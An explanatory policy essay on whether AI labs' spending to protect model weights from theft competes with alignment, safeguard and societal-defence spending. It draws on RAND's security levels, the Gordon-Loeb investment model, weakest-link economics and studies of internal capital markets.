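# Whether AI weight security and other safety spending compete for the same budget

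## What are the budgets, and what would it mean for them to compete?

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. The companies that build the most capable models, often called labs, spend money to protect the weights from theft. Labs, governments and charitable foundations also spend money on other ways to make advanced AI less dangerous, including research into how models behave and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Some people in AI policy think that labs should spend less on preventing theft and more on protections that still work after a theft. That advice assumes that money saved on security would go to other safety work, but whether it would depends on whose budget the money comes from.

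### What a thief would get

A leading model is expensive to train but costs very little to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without paying to train it. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure of the network before training, but RAND considered this harder to protect than the weights, and the weights themselves may reveal it.

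For the owner, then, theft means that a rival gets for free what took years and a fortune to make. For the public, the worry is that a thief can use the model without the lab's monitoring and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, compares stolen weights with weights that a developer has deliberately published, which anyone can retrain to stop refusing and nobody can recall. The closed models that thieves would target are on average more capable than the published ones, and thieves do not share a company's fear of lawsuits or bad press. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows labs' safety practices, adds that a developer whose best models leak immediately can hardly put safety first without falling behind its competitors.

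Much of the public's loss from a break-in never appears in the lab's accounts. The policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if a break-in stays secret, users and national security may suffer at no cost to the company. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality.

Nobody knows how often such thefts happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

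### The five security levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the strongest attacker that a system at each level could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor authentication |
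| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disloyal employees | An insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

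Each level includes the measures of those below it, and the cost rises steeply. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that labs can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They estimate that SL5 would take five years or more, with active help from national security agencies. Three of these authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs and governments, and they disclose their interest in the field's growth.

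RAND found that experts closely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the highest levels. Some interviewees thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for that level, and it still defines SL5 cautiously, as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations.

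### What the money buys

Weight security means the spending and rules that protect a model's weights from theft. For example, a lab might buy equipment that limits how fast data can leave the machines running the model. Brundage explains that this is promising because a model with a trillion parameters fills a few terabytes, and almost nobody who uses it, even inside the lab, needs direct access to the weights. The lab can therefore let the model's answers out without releasing the file. Spending on weights alone is hard to isolate because the same guards and login systems also protect other secrets. These include the techniques and know-how behind the models, to which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale.

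Alignment research aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. A lab doing this work pays for researchers and computing time, for instance to test how its newest model responds to several kinds of safety training. In *Implications of the AI security gap*, a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expects most safety work in the next few years to take roughly this form.

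A third kind of spending goes into safeguards, which limit what a model will do for its users. Only some of them would still work after a theft. A filter that checks users' questions runs on the lab's servers, so it would not restrict a stolen copy of the model. A lab can also pay staff to remove hazardous texts from the training data. This affects the weights themselves, so a stolen copy would have the same safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this method held up against hostile retraining ten times better than defences added later, though it may reduce some useful abilities.

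Societal defence happens outside the lab and limits harm regardless of who holds a model. A typical purchase is software that flags dangerous genetic sequences before a company synthesises the DNA. Alignment research, safeguards and societal defence together make up other safety spending, which the advocates of a shift want to increase.

Three kinds of funder provide the money, and none of them funds only weight security or only other safety work. Labs pay for their own security and for the research and safeguards that go into their products. They occasionally fund broader work, such as the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund that Microsoft and OpenAI set up. Among governments, the US military research agency DARPA funds a project to translate old software into a safer programming language, and Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants, up to £4 million in total, for projects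 that protect societal systems. Governments could also pay for weight security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get American AI systems to SL5.

Philanthropic funders have supported security work from the start, since gifts paid for the RAND study that defined the security levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a nonprofit's project to draft a roadmap and standard for SL5, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at labs. For other safety work, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI, though the part that reaches resilience may be much smaller.

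### The case for moving the money

A state that wants a lab's weights badly enough may well get them, whatever the lab spends. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recounts that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property, and China still stole many of the designs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a security expert told him China could probably take the weights of a human-level AI if it made this its top priority, even after a private crash programme at the labs. That is one unnamed expert's opinion, but it fits the more pessimistic views that RAND heard.

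Theft is also only one way dangerous abilities spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner observes that once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done a couple of years later on a laptop with a good gaming chip. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only a good enough model, and sooner or later he can get one without stealing it. On this view, weight security can at most delay the spread. Toner wants society to use that time for measures such as stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and helping the companies that run critical infrastructure.

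Suppose, to use invented numbers, that spending another $100 million on security would cut the best attackers' chance of stealing a lab's model from 80% to 70%, so that theft would still be likely. Spending the same $100 million on vaccines or on fixing vulnerable software would reduce the damage from a stolen model, and also from one that its developer released openly.

This argument can be taken too far. Toner herself favours keeping the newest models private for a while, since without a delay there is no time to prepare. *Implications of the AI security gap* adds that a lab which cannot stop the strongest states can still shut out everybody else, and that a state which steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. Brundage disagrees with people he calls "security doomers", who think protection against states is impossible or would slow research too much. He notes that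 the secret keys behind internet encryption would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. So the argument is a weak objection to basic security, and applies mainly to the last steps up the scale, where success is least likely and each improvement costs the most.

### The reply

Even if all of this is right, the advice may still be mistaken because of where the money comes from. A lab guards its weights for commercial reasons, as a drug company guards its formulas, and RAND notes that this motive has always existed apart from any danger to the public. If a lab decided that stopping the best state hackers was hopeless and cancelled the project, it would have no commercial reason to give the savings to its alignment researchers, let alone to pay for a vaccine stockpile. It could buy more chips instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers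 bear only some of the potential cost of the risks from their models and have little incentive to invest in societal resilience. If that is right, money the lab saved on security would not go to biosecurity.

The reply is most convincing for security that a lab would buy out of self-interest. Gekker and colleagues argue that self-interest stops justifying the spending somewhere before SL5, because each further layer costs much more than the last while much of the benefit goes to society. Beyond that point, someone has to pay for the public's benefit, and a government or foundation that does so might otherwise have spent the money on biosecurity. Security could also leave less for other safety work within a lab if its leaders will give up only a limited amount for safety overall, though Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that developers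 do not always decide this way.

### Three tests for competition

Whether two budgets compete depends on whether one decision-maker controls both, whether their total is fixed, and whether one would grow if the other shrank.

A family with $200 set aside for home safety has to choose between a stronger lock and a smoke alarm. If it skips the lock, it can afford the alarm. But skipping the lock won't get the family an alarm if the landlord was going to pay for the lock, or if the family would spend the savings on a weekend away.

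Whether someone can move money between security and other safety work can depend on their position. A lab's head of security cannot give money to the alignment team, but the chief executive can move money between the two teams. Neither can increase DARPA's budget by cancelling a security contract.

Budget totals are rarely fixed for good. One that nobody can enlarge this quarter may double by next year. A foundation that has settled its grant budget for the year has a nearly fixed total, while a lab that can raise more from investors may be able to hire both guards and researchers in the same month.

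The question about growth decides whether the budgets compete, and a yes to the other two only makes a yes to this one more likely. A chief executive may control both budgets under a firm ceiling and still put every dollar cut from security into computing power. Money is fungible only if its holder can move it to another use and would do so, and people who argue from budgets tend to check only whether the holder can. The answer is also a matter of degree. If 30 cents of each dollar cut from security go to alignment research, the pass-through rate is 30 percent, and anyone who recommends the cut has to show that those 30 cents would do more good there than the whole dollar did in security.

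## How much weight security will a lab buy for commercial reasons alone?

If a lab buys some security purely out of self-interest, advice to spend the money elsewhere can affect only what the lab buys beyond that amount, or what others want it to buy. It therefore helps to know roughly how much security a purely self-interested lab would buy.

### Who loses what in a theft

A lab whose weights are stolen loses its position as the only seller of the model. It still has the model, and it had already spent the training money before the theft. But a rival with a copy has no training costs to recover, so it can charge less, and it can start work on the next model from the same point as the lab. Customers may also leave. A bank that sends confidential documents to a lab will reasonably wonder how safe they are if the lab could not protect its own most valuable file.

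Encryption is an example of how losses can fall on people outside the lab. In the first week of December 2026, the US government disclosed that AI labs had made discoveries that could threaten widely used encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) points out that an adversary who obtained the same discoveries, by theft or by its own research, could in theory unlock huge amounts of sensitive Western data. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If someone stole a model capable of such work and had it repeat the discovery, the victims would include banks and governments that had never bought anything from the lab.

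Sometimes a theft hurts the lab more than it hurts society. Suppose a rival steals a model and sells access to it at half the price. The lab may lose billions, but its former customers gain much of what it loses. A lab that faced only this sort of thief might spend more on security than is best for society. Society's loss is larger than the lab's when thieves use the model to do damage, or when a government counts a foreign rival's gain as its own country's loss. Both seem likely for the most capable models, though nobody has a good estimate of how much larger society's loss would be.

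### Threats other than weight theft

A lab's security staff have to protect customers' data and the hiring process as well as the weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic told investors in a filing before its November 2026 stock-market listing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

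A rival can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model to imitate the answers. This technique is called distillation. Keeping the weights on an isolated server doesn't prevent it, because the rival uses the model as a customer. Anthropic alleges that seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have carried out distillation attacks since February 2026, the news site CyberScoop reports. Anthropic has an interest in making this allegation because it competes with those labs, but the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued their own warning in September 2026.

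To stop distillation, a lab has to check who its customers are and look for accounts that ask questions in bulk, and money spent on that doesn't protect the weights from theft. Distillation also weakens the commercial reason to guard the weights, because if rivals can already imitate a good part of the model from its answers, the lab has less of a lead to lose.

A growing security budget is therefore poor evidence that the weights are getting safer, although some spending meant for other purposes also protects them. For example, a lab that bought better login systems only to protect customer records would also make its weights harder to steal.

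### How much a selfish firm should spend

The standard way to estimate how much security a firm will buy for commercial reasons is the model in Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In the model, a breach would cost the firm an amount L, and it happens with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra on security. The firm chooses how much extra to spend, z, and the breach probability function S(z) gives the probability that remains, so S(0) = v. The model assumes diminishing returns, so each further dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the one before.

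Without any spending, the firm's expected loss is v × L. Its net benefit from security is the expected loss it avoids minus the bill:

Net benefit = [v − S(z)] × L − z

The firm should go on spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. It should stop at the amount z* where the two are equal:

−S′(z*) × L = 1

Here S′ is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending. Spending lowers the probability, so S′ is negative and the formula needs a minus sign. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the firm should spend nothing.

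Gordon and Loeb analyzed two families of functions, S(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β and S(z) = v^(αz + 1), in which α and β describe how well the spending works. In both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the second family, the best amount as a share of the expected loss is ln(k)/k, where k = αvL × ln(1/v). This share is largest when k equals e (about 2.718), which makes it 1/e.

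With these functions, a firm with an expected loss of $100 million should spend at most about $37 million on security, and often much less. Beyond some point, more security costs more than it saves in expected losses.

An invented case shows what this means for a lab. Suppose that a lab with no special protection has a 20% chance of losing its weights, and that spending z million dollars reduces the chance to 0.2/(0.01z + 1). The first $100 million halves it to 10%, while the second $100 million only brings it down to 6.7%. If a theft would cost the lab $10 billion, its expected loss without protection is $2 billion. For a function of this shape the optimum is

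z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α = (√20 − 1)/0.01 ≈ 347

The lab should spend about $347 million, some 17% of its expected loss, and accept a remaining 4.5% chance of theft.

Now suppose that the theft would cost everyone, including the lab, a total of $100 billion. The same formula then gives security spending of about $1,314 million, which would leave a 1.4% chance of theft. That is $967 million more than the lab would spend for commercial reasons alone. The last dollar the lab spends for those reasons reduces its own expected loss by one dollar and the total expected loss by ten. Spending the additional $967 million would reduce the total expected loss by about $3.1 billion, but only about $306 million of that would be the lab's, so a lab that considered only its own finances would be right not to spend it.

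Shared defences narrow the difference a little. If the same controls also protect customer data, and a break-in would expose both, the lab counts both losses when it sets its budget. Adding a $5 billion loss for the data raises its best spending from $347 million to $448 million, and the extra spending also protects the weights.

### How far the answer depends on the function

Nobody knows what the breach probability function for model weights looks like. Labs do not publish how often attackers get in, and the attacks that matter most are rare or secret. The choice of function greatly changes how much security a lab would buy for commercial reasons, even when the starting risk stays at 20% and the losses stay the same.

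| Assumed chance of theft after spending z | What it means | Lab's optimum | Society's optimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2/(0.01z + 1) | $100 million halves the chance | $347 million | $1,314 million | $967 million |
| 0.2 × e^(−0.01z) | Every $100 million removes 63% of the remaining chance | $300 million | $530 million | $230 million |
| 0.2/(0.0005z + 1) | Halving the chance takes $2 billion | $0 | $4,325 million | $4,325 million |

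In the second row, security spending is so effective that the lab cuts the chance of theft to 1% out of self-interest alone, so the public would want little more. The third row describes a threat that each dollar of security reduces only slightly, which many experts believe is true of top-priority state operations. The lab's first dollar of spending would return at most a dollar to it, so it spends nothing, while the public would want it to spend over $4 billion.

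The functions in the table are all smooth, but real security may come in large lumps. A completely isolated network, for example, protects nothing until it is finished. Suppose the lab that has spent its $347 million, and still faces a 4.5% chance of theft, could halve that chance with a $1 billion project. The project would save the lab about $224 million in expected losses and save everyone together about $2.2 billion. The lab would turn it down, and there is no smaller version it could buy.

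The 37% rule also fails when security can only be bought in large, indivisible projects. If a $1.9 billion project would eliminate an expected loss of $2 billion, and nothing cheaper would help at all, a firm should spend 95% of its expected loss. Jan Willemson showed in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) that the rule can fail even under Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions. Willemson constructed a function that justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss, and one that gets arbitrarily close to 100% if the assumptions are loosened slightly. The rule is a useful warning against assuming that a firm will spend as much as it stands to lose, but it can't be used to cap a lab's security budget. Even with these changes, a lab that counts only its own losses will never choose to spend more than one that counts everyone's, provided the total loss is larger.

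### When a rival is easier to rob

The calculation so far ignores other labs' models, but a thief who wants a capable model may not care whose it is. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the general problem with a low-lying island where each resident maintains the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so residents who build higher than their neighbours get no extra protection. Hal Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). He found that when everyone's safety depends on the weakest participant, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety for all, and the system becomes less reliable as more participants join.

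Suppose two labs have equally capable models, and a determined thief has a 4% chance of success at the careful lab and a 20% chance at the careless one. If the thief tries only the easier target, the public's risk stays at 20% even if the careful lab cuts the thief's chance there to 1%. If the thief tries both labs, with independent chances at each, the chance of at least one theft is 23.2%, and the careful lab's improvement lowers it to 20.8%. If the careless lab instead matched the careful lab's original 4%, it would fall to 7.8%.

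The careful lab also has less reason to protect its weights if its rival guards its own poorly. It secures them partly to keep its lead over anyone who might steal them, and a leak of the rival's equally good model would destroy that lead anyway. The careful lab still has its reputation to protect, and it may even gain customers if the rival's model is stolen.

This problem is worst when several labs have equally good models. When one lab's model is clearly ahead, a thief can't steal an equally good one elsewhere, so the public gets the full benefit of that lab's security for as long as the lead lasts.

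Anthropic's published policy fits this reasoning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and that it names RAND's SL4. A company that has not reached SL4 can recommend it for everyone without contradiction, because reaching it alone would be expensive and bring limited public benefit. The position also suits a company that would rather not pay first, an excuse it would lose if the standards were compulsory.

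### Where the labs have stopped

Commercial motives explain the lower levels of RAND's scale well. RAND observed that the measures at these levels match ordinary industry practice, and companies outside AI use multifactor authentication too. If labs acted mainly out of self-interest, they would probably meet these levels without much prompting and slow down somewhere above them.

According to Faisal's account, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached even SL3, which is too low to stop a capable state.

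Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact level, since an outsider can easily miss controls that a company keeps quiet about, and Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report. But it does little to weaken the main finding, which Anthropic had already conceded. In its August 2026 risk report, the company admitted that it did not yet protect models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 well enough. The report describes two groups as "out of scope" for Anthropic's current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers). Anthropic added that no leading developer meets the bar and that it is investing heavily to get there.

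Anthropic originally set the scope of those safeguards partly on grounds of public danger. Its internal standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning weakens as models improve. Commenting on the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) observes that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3", even though the August report covers an internal model somewhat more capable than any the company had released.

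Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. She told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more," as quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). The Gordon-Loeb model offers an explanation of how executives could believe their own public warnings and still approve a smaller security budget than those warnings imply. When they speak about catastrophe, they are describing the total loss, but when they approve a budget, they are comparing its cost with the part of the loss that would fall on the company.

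A lab near SL3 may still be improving its security, since Gekker and colleagues estimated that reaching SL4 takes two to three years even for a lab with the money. Mehta reports Rosen's view that going further would require labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, which could slow the development of new models. The cost of that delay has to be part of z, and it may exceed the spending on equipment and salaries. The evidence fits a commercial stopping point around SL3, but a single assessment of two companies isn't enough to tell whether a lab has stopped there or is still improving slowly.

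### Whether rising value will close the gap

Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the nonprofit Palisade Research, argues in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that commercial incentives fail at the highest security levels. A good reason to agree is that a lab may lose least to the attackers who could do the most harm to everyone else. A criminal gang or a rival company takes something the lab could have sold, but an intelligence agency that wants a model for breaking into foreign networks takes no customers away. The agency also has strong reason to keep the theft secret, which protects the lab's reputation. If a secret theft by a state cost the lab only $1 billion, then on the first function in the table the lab would spend about $41 million to prevent it, while the public would still want it to spend $1,314 million.

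This argument is weaker when a state gives stolen weights to domestic companies. The labs that Anthropic accuses of distillation are its direct competitors, and Anthropic would lose a good deal of business if a government gave them the weights.

Optimists can reply that labs will protect their weights better as the weights become more valuable each year, and the model partly supports this. If the lab's own loss rises from $10 billion to $100 billion, its best spending rises from $347 million to $1,314 million, which was the best amount for society before the rise. On the function where money works slowly, the same change takes the lab from spending nothing to spending over $4 billion. A more valuable generation of models could therefore justify defences that made no commercial sense for the previous one.

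But the public's losses will probably grow as well, since a more valuable model is usually more dangerous to lose. If the total loss also rises tenfold, to $1 trillion, society's optimum on the first function becomes about $4,372 million, and the shortfall grows from $967 million to about $3,058 million. The gap shrinks if the lab bears a larger share of the loss. If it bore half of a $100 billion loss rather than a tenth, it would spend $900 million of the $1,314 million that is optimal for society. Lawsuits could raise the lab's share, and so could large customers leaving after a breach.

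Labs are doing more than they used to. Constantin, summarising another Financial Times report, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures will make spying harder, but many belong to the insider-threat programmes that RAND lists at SL3. Labs seem more likely to be finishing that level than moving on to SL5.

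Attackers are improving at the same time. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state-sponsored groups had over individuals. In one case from the report, CyberScoop notes, an intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If such progress doubled the unprotected chance of theft in the example from 20% to 40%, the lab's best level of spending commercially would rise by about half, from $347 million to $532 million, but the remaining chance of theft would still rise from 4.5% to 6.3%.

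Anthropic plans to go further and complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects, meant to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, by the time its models can largely automate AI research. At that stage the lab would depend on the weights for much of its research as well as its revenue, so self-interest might justify defences that look extravagant now. The projects are part of a larger set of precautions. thezvi judges that Anthropic is not close to completing the full set, and that the full set would not be enough.

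## Inside a lab, does money for security come out of other safety work?

When a lab buys more security than its commercial interests justify, what it gives up depends on how its executives divide the budget. They could plausibly divide it in three ways, and a change in the cost of security has a different effect under each.

### Three ways to divide the money

A hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year: $8.5 billion on computing power, $1 billion on products and general staff, $200 million on security and $300 million on other safety work.

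A lab may treat security as a business cost, like insurance or legal advice, and budget for it separately from alignment work. The head of security then asks for as much as the likely losses justify. If security costs rise by $100 million, the lab pays the extra or accepts a higher risk of theft. If they fall by $100 million, the lab makes a larger profit. The alignment team's budget stays the same in both cases.

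Or the executives may set one allowance for all safety work, here $500 million, and let their safety staff divide it. Other safety work then gets $200 million if the security bill rises by $100 million, and $400 million if it falls by $100 million. This assumes that the lab has to reach a fixed level of protection, perhaps because it has promised a government that it will. A lab that is free to choose might respond to higher prices by buying less security. If it always gave 40% of the allowance to security and its price doubled, the lab would have half as much security and the same amount of alignment research as before.

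The executives may also let every project compete with every other for money. The economists Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein describe companies as having internal markets, in which headquarters allocates capital to the business units. In such a market, a dollar saved on security goes wherever the executives expect the most from it. If they spread a $100 million saving in proportion to the lab's other budgets, about $87 million goes to computing power, $10 million to products and staff, and $3 million to other safety work. A lab that badly needs chips might spend the whole saving on them.

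| How the lab budgets | Other safety work if security costs $100 million more | Other safety work if security costs $100 million less | Pass-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pots | No change | No change | 0 |
| Shared safety allowance | Loses $100 million | Gains $100 million | 1 |
| Company-wide choice, in proportion | Loses about $3 million | Gains about $3 million | About 0.03 |

A real lab probably mixes these methods. It buys login systems because any large company does, and it may weigh an isolated network against the delay to its next model. Labs appear to have stopped around SL3, which suggests that separate budgets pay for the lower levels. But people who want to shift money to other safety work want to cut spending on the upper levels, and a lab that spends money there has already decided to make a sacrifice for safety. A shared safety budget is therefore most plausible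 for the upper levels.

Spending on security and on other safety work can also rise and fall together. Filters on users' questions don't restrict a stolen copy of a model, so executives who gave up on preventing theft might reasonably spend less on filters too. The pass-through rate for filters would then be below zero. Safeguards that still work after a theft, such as removing hazardous texts from the training data, might get more money.

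### When a lab has a safety budget

The shared allowance is close to what Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls a "safety budget" in a 2026 essay on when the idea is useful. He defines it as the amount of usefulness a developer will sacrifice for safety. The sacrifice may be money, slower work or not releasing a model. Safety advocates can look for techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or try to persuade the developer to sacrifice more.

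The idea fits a developer who agrees with the advocate about what matters and how likely the dangers are, but who is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks letting it catch up would be disastrous. Such a developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. It would move money from security to alignment as soon as it believed that alignment did more good, so the pass-through rate would be high. But it has probably already made every such move it knows about, so outside advice would change its budget only by bringing new evidence.

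Even this developer's safety budget isn't fixed. Shlegeris argues that a developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful, if each further gain in progress matters less to it than the last. Business growth could then fund both security and alignment research. Shlegeris expects the effect to be weaker than it first appears, because advances spread to other companies through products, new hires and hacking.

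A company that doesn't share the advocate's views can also have a safety budget, if the advocate can bargain with it. Suppose a group of valuable engineers threatens to quit, and the executives agree to safety measures costing up to $50 million. If the engineers choose the measures, they will pick the ones they think work best. They could drop a demand for better network equipment and ask instead for $50 million of computing time for alignment research. Shlegeris thinks staff are well placed to make such bargains because they know what to ask for and can see whether the company keeps its word.

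However, when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities, Shlegeris writes, there is no general budget for an advocate to enlarge or redirect, and each measure has its own political prospects. An outside risk assessor has to make arguments that some important audience will accept, so the company works on whatever the assessor can defend to that audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, partly based on how easily an inspector can verify them. Employees may be angry about something that hardly affects the risk.

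Suppose a government requires a lab to reach SL4 and the lab spends $400 million to comply. If the government drops the requirement, the lab has no reason to give the money to its alignment team, since nobody was pressing it to spend that much on safety in general. This may be common for security, because an inspector can check whether a network is isolated more easily than whether a research programme is making a model's goals safer.

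Outside pressure can also lead a company to fund the wrong kind of safety work. A company that mainly wants to look responsible might move money from a cancelled security project to safety work that is visible but useless, which Shlegeris calls "safety theater".

Shlegeris thinks it plausible that outside pressure will matter more than simple bargains, and expects both to play a part. The essay is an argument about incentives and has no data on what labs spend. But it suggests that employees who can trade one concession for another have a much better chance of redirecting the money than a policy researcher who publishes an essay.

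### How much has to get through

Suppose that a lab cuts D dollars from security. Let s be the expected harm that each of those dollars was preventing, a the harm that a dollar of other safety work would prevent, and p the pass-through rate. The cut gives up protection worth D × s. Only p × D dollars reach other safety work, where they prevent harm worth p × D × a. If the rest of the money has no effect on risk, then

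Net benefit = D × (p × a − s)

The cut therefore reduces risk only if

p × a > s, which is the same as a/s > 1/p

For example, suppose each dollar spent on security prevents $2 of expected harm, each dollar spent on other safety work prevents $10, and the lab cuts its security spending by $100 million.

| Pass-through rate | How effective other safety work has to be | Money that reaches it | Harm it prevents | Harm security no longer prevents | Net benefit |
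|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No amount is enough | $0 | $0 | $200 million | −$200 million |
| 0.1 | More than 10 times as effective as security | $10 million | $100 million | $200 million | −$100 million |
| 0.8 | More than 1.25 times as effective | $80 million | $800 million | $200 million | $600 million |

If other safety work is five times as effective per dollar as security, cutting security breaks even at a rate of 0.2, meaning that 20 cents of each dollar cut goes to other safety work. The cut is justified at a rate of 0.8, but at 0.1 the lab should keep its security spending.

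The value of a has to describe what the lab would really buy. If an advocate has the best alignment project in mind but the lab would spend the money on a glossy safety report, a has to describe the report. Likewise, s has to describe the dollars that the lab would cut from security. These are probably the least productive dollars in the security budget, which helps the advocate's case, but a deep cut would also remove some of the cheap measures that provide most of the protection.

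The formula also assumes that the money which goes elsewhere is harmless. Some people in AI safety would dispute this, because a lab that spends its savings on chips may build dangerous models sooner. If each of those dollars adds an amount h of expected harm, the condition becomes

p × a > s + (1 − p) × h

With h at 50 cents and a pass-through rate of 0.1, the cut is justified only if other safety work prevents more than $24.50 of harm per dollar, over 12 times as much as security. Someone who thinks faster progress at this lab makes the world safer would give h a negative value, which would make the cut easier to justify.

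A person who doesn't know how a lab budgets can average the possible rates, if s and a are the same in each case. With a 70% chance of separate pots, a 10% chance of a shared allowance and a 20% chance of company-wide choice at a rate of 0.03, the average rate is 0.106, of which 0.1 comes from the chance of a shared allowance. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore disagree about the cut because only one of them thinks a shared allowance is likely.

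The same test applies to increases in a lab's security spending. An extra dollar reduces risk if s is greater than p × a, where p is now the share of that dollar that comes out of other safety work. But p may differ between increases and cuts. A lab might take money from its alignment budget to cover an unexpected security bill, but spend any later savings on chips. With the numbers above, if p were 0.8 for increases and 0.1 for cuts, either change would increase risk.

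### What oil companies did with a shared purse

No published study seems to have measured how a lab's other safety spending changes with its security spending. But economists have studied other companies in which one part suddenly had less money or more.

Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) used the 1986 collapse in oil prices to test whether businesses within the same company have separate budgets. Many oil companies also owned businesses unrelated to oil. If those businesses had separate budgets based on their own prospects, cheaper oil should not have reduced their investment. Lamont compared investment by 39 such businesses, owned by 26 companies, with the median in their industries, so that a bad year for an entire industry would not distort the result.

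The oil companies cut investment in these units significantly compared with the rest of each industry. Investment as a share of a unit's sales fell by 1.46 percentage points on average and by 0.95 points at the median. For a unit with $1 billion in sales, the average cut would be $14.6 million. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before. This matters for a lab because an alignment team brings in little revenue and depends on money from the rest of the company.

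Lamont argued that the companies cut investment because they had less cash and could not easily replace it by borrowing. Calvin Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, disputed this in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997). He reasoned that if a shortage of cash had forced the cuts, a company's cash flow should have fallen by more than its investment. This happened at only 12 of the 26 companies. Cash flow rose at six of the others, including DuPont, which cut its capital spending by $309 million even though its cash flow was over $750 million higher than in 1985.

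The companies also had other money. Their combined cash and securities grew by more than a quarter in 1986, to $31.5 billion, and more than half of them bought back their own shares. Schnure found only two that looked short of money, Zapata and Fina. Even so, Fina's chemical business cut its investment by 0.95 points, the median for the sample, which was in line with the companies that had enough money.

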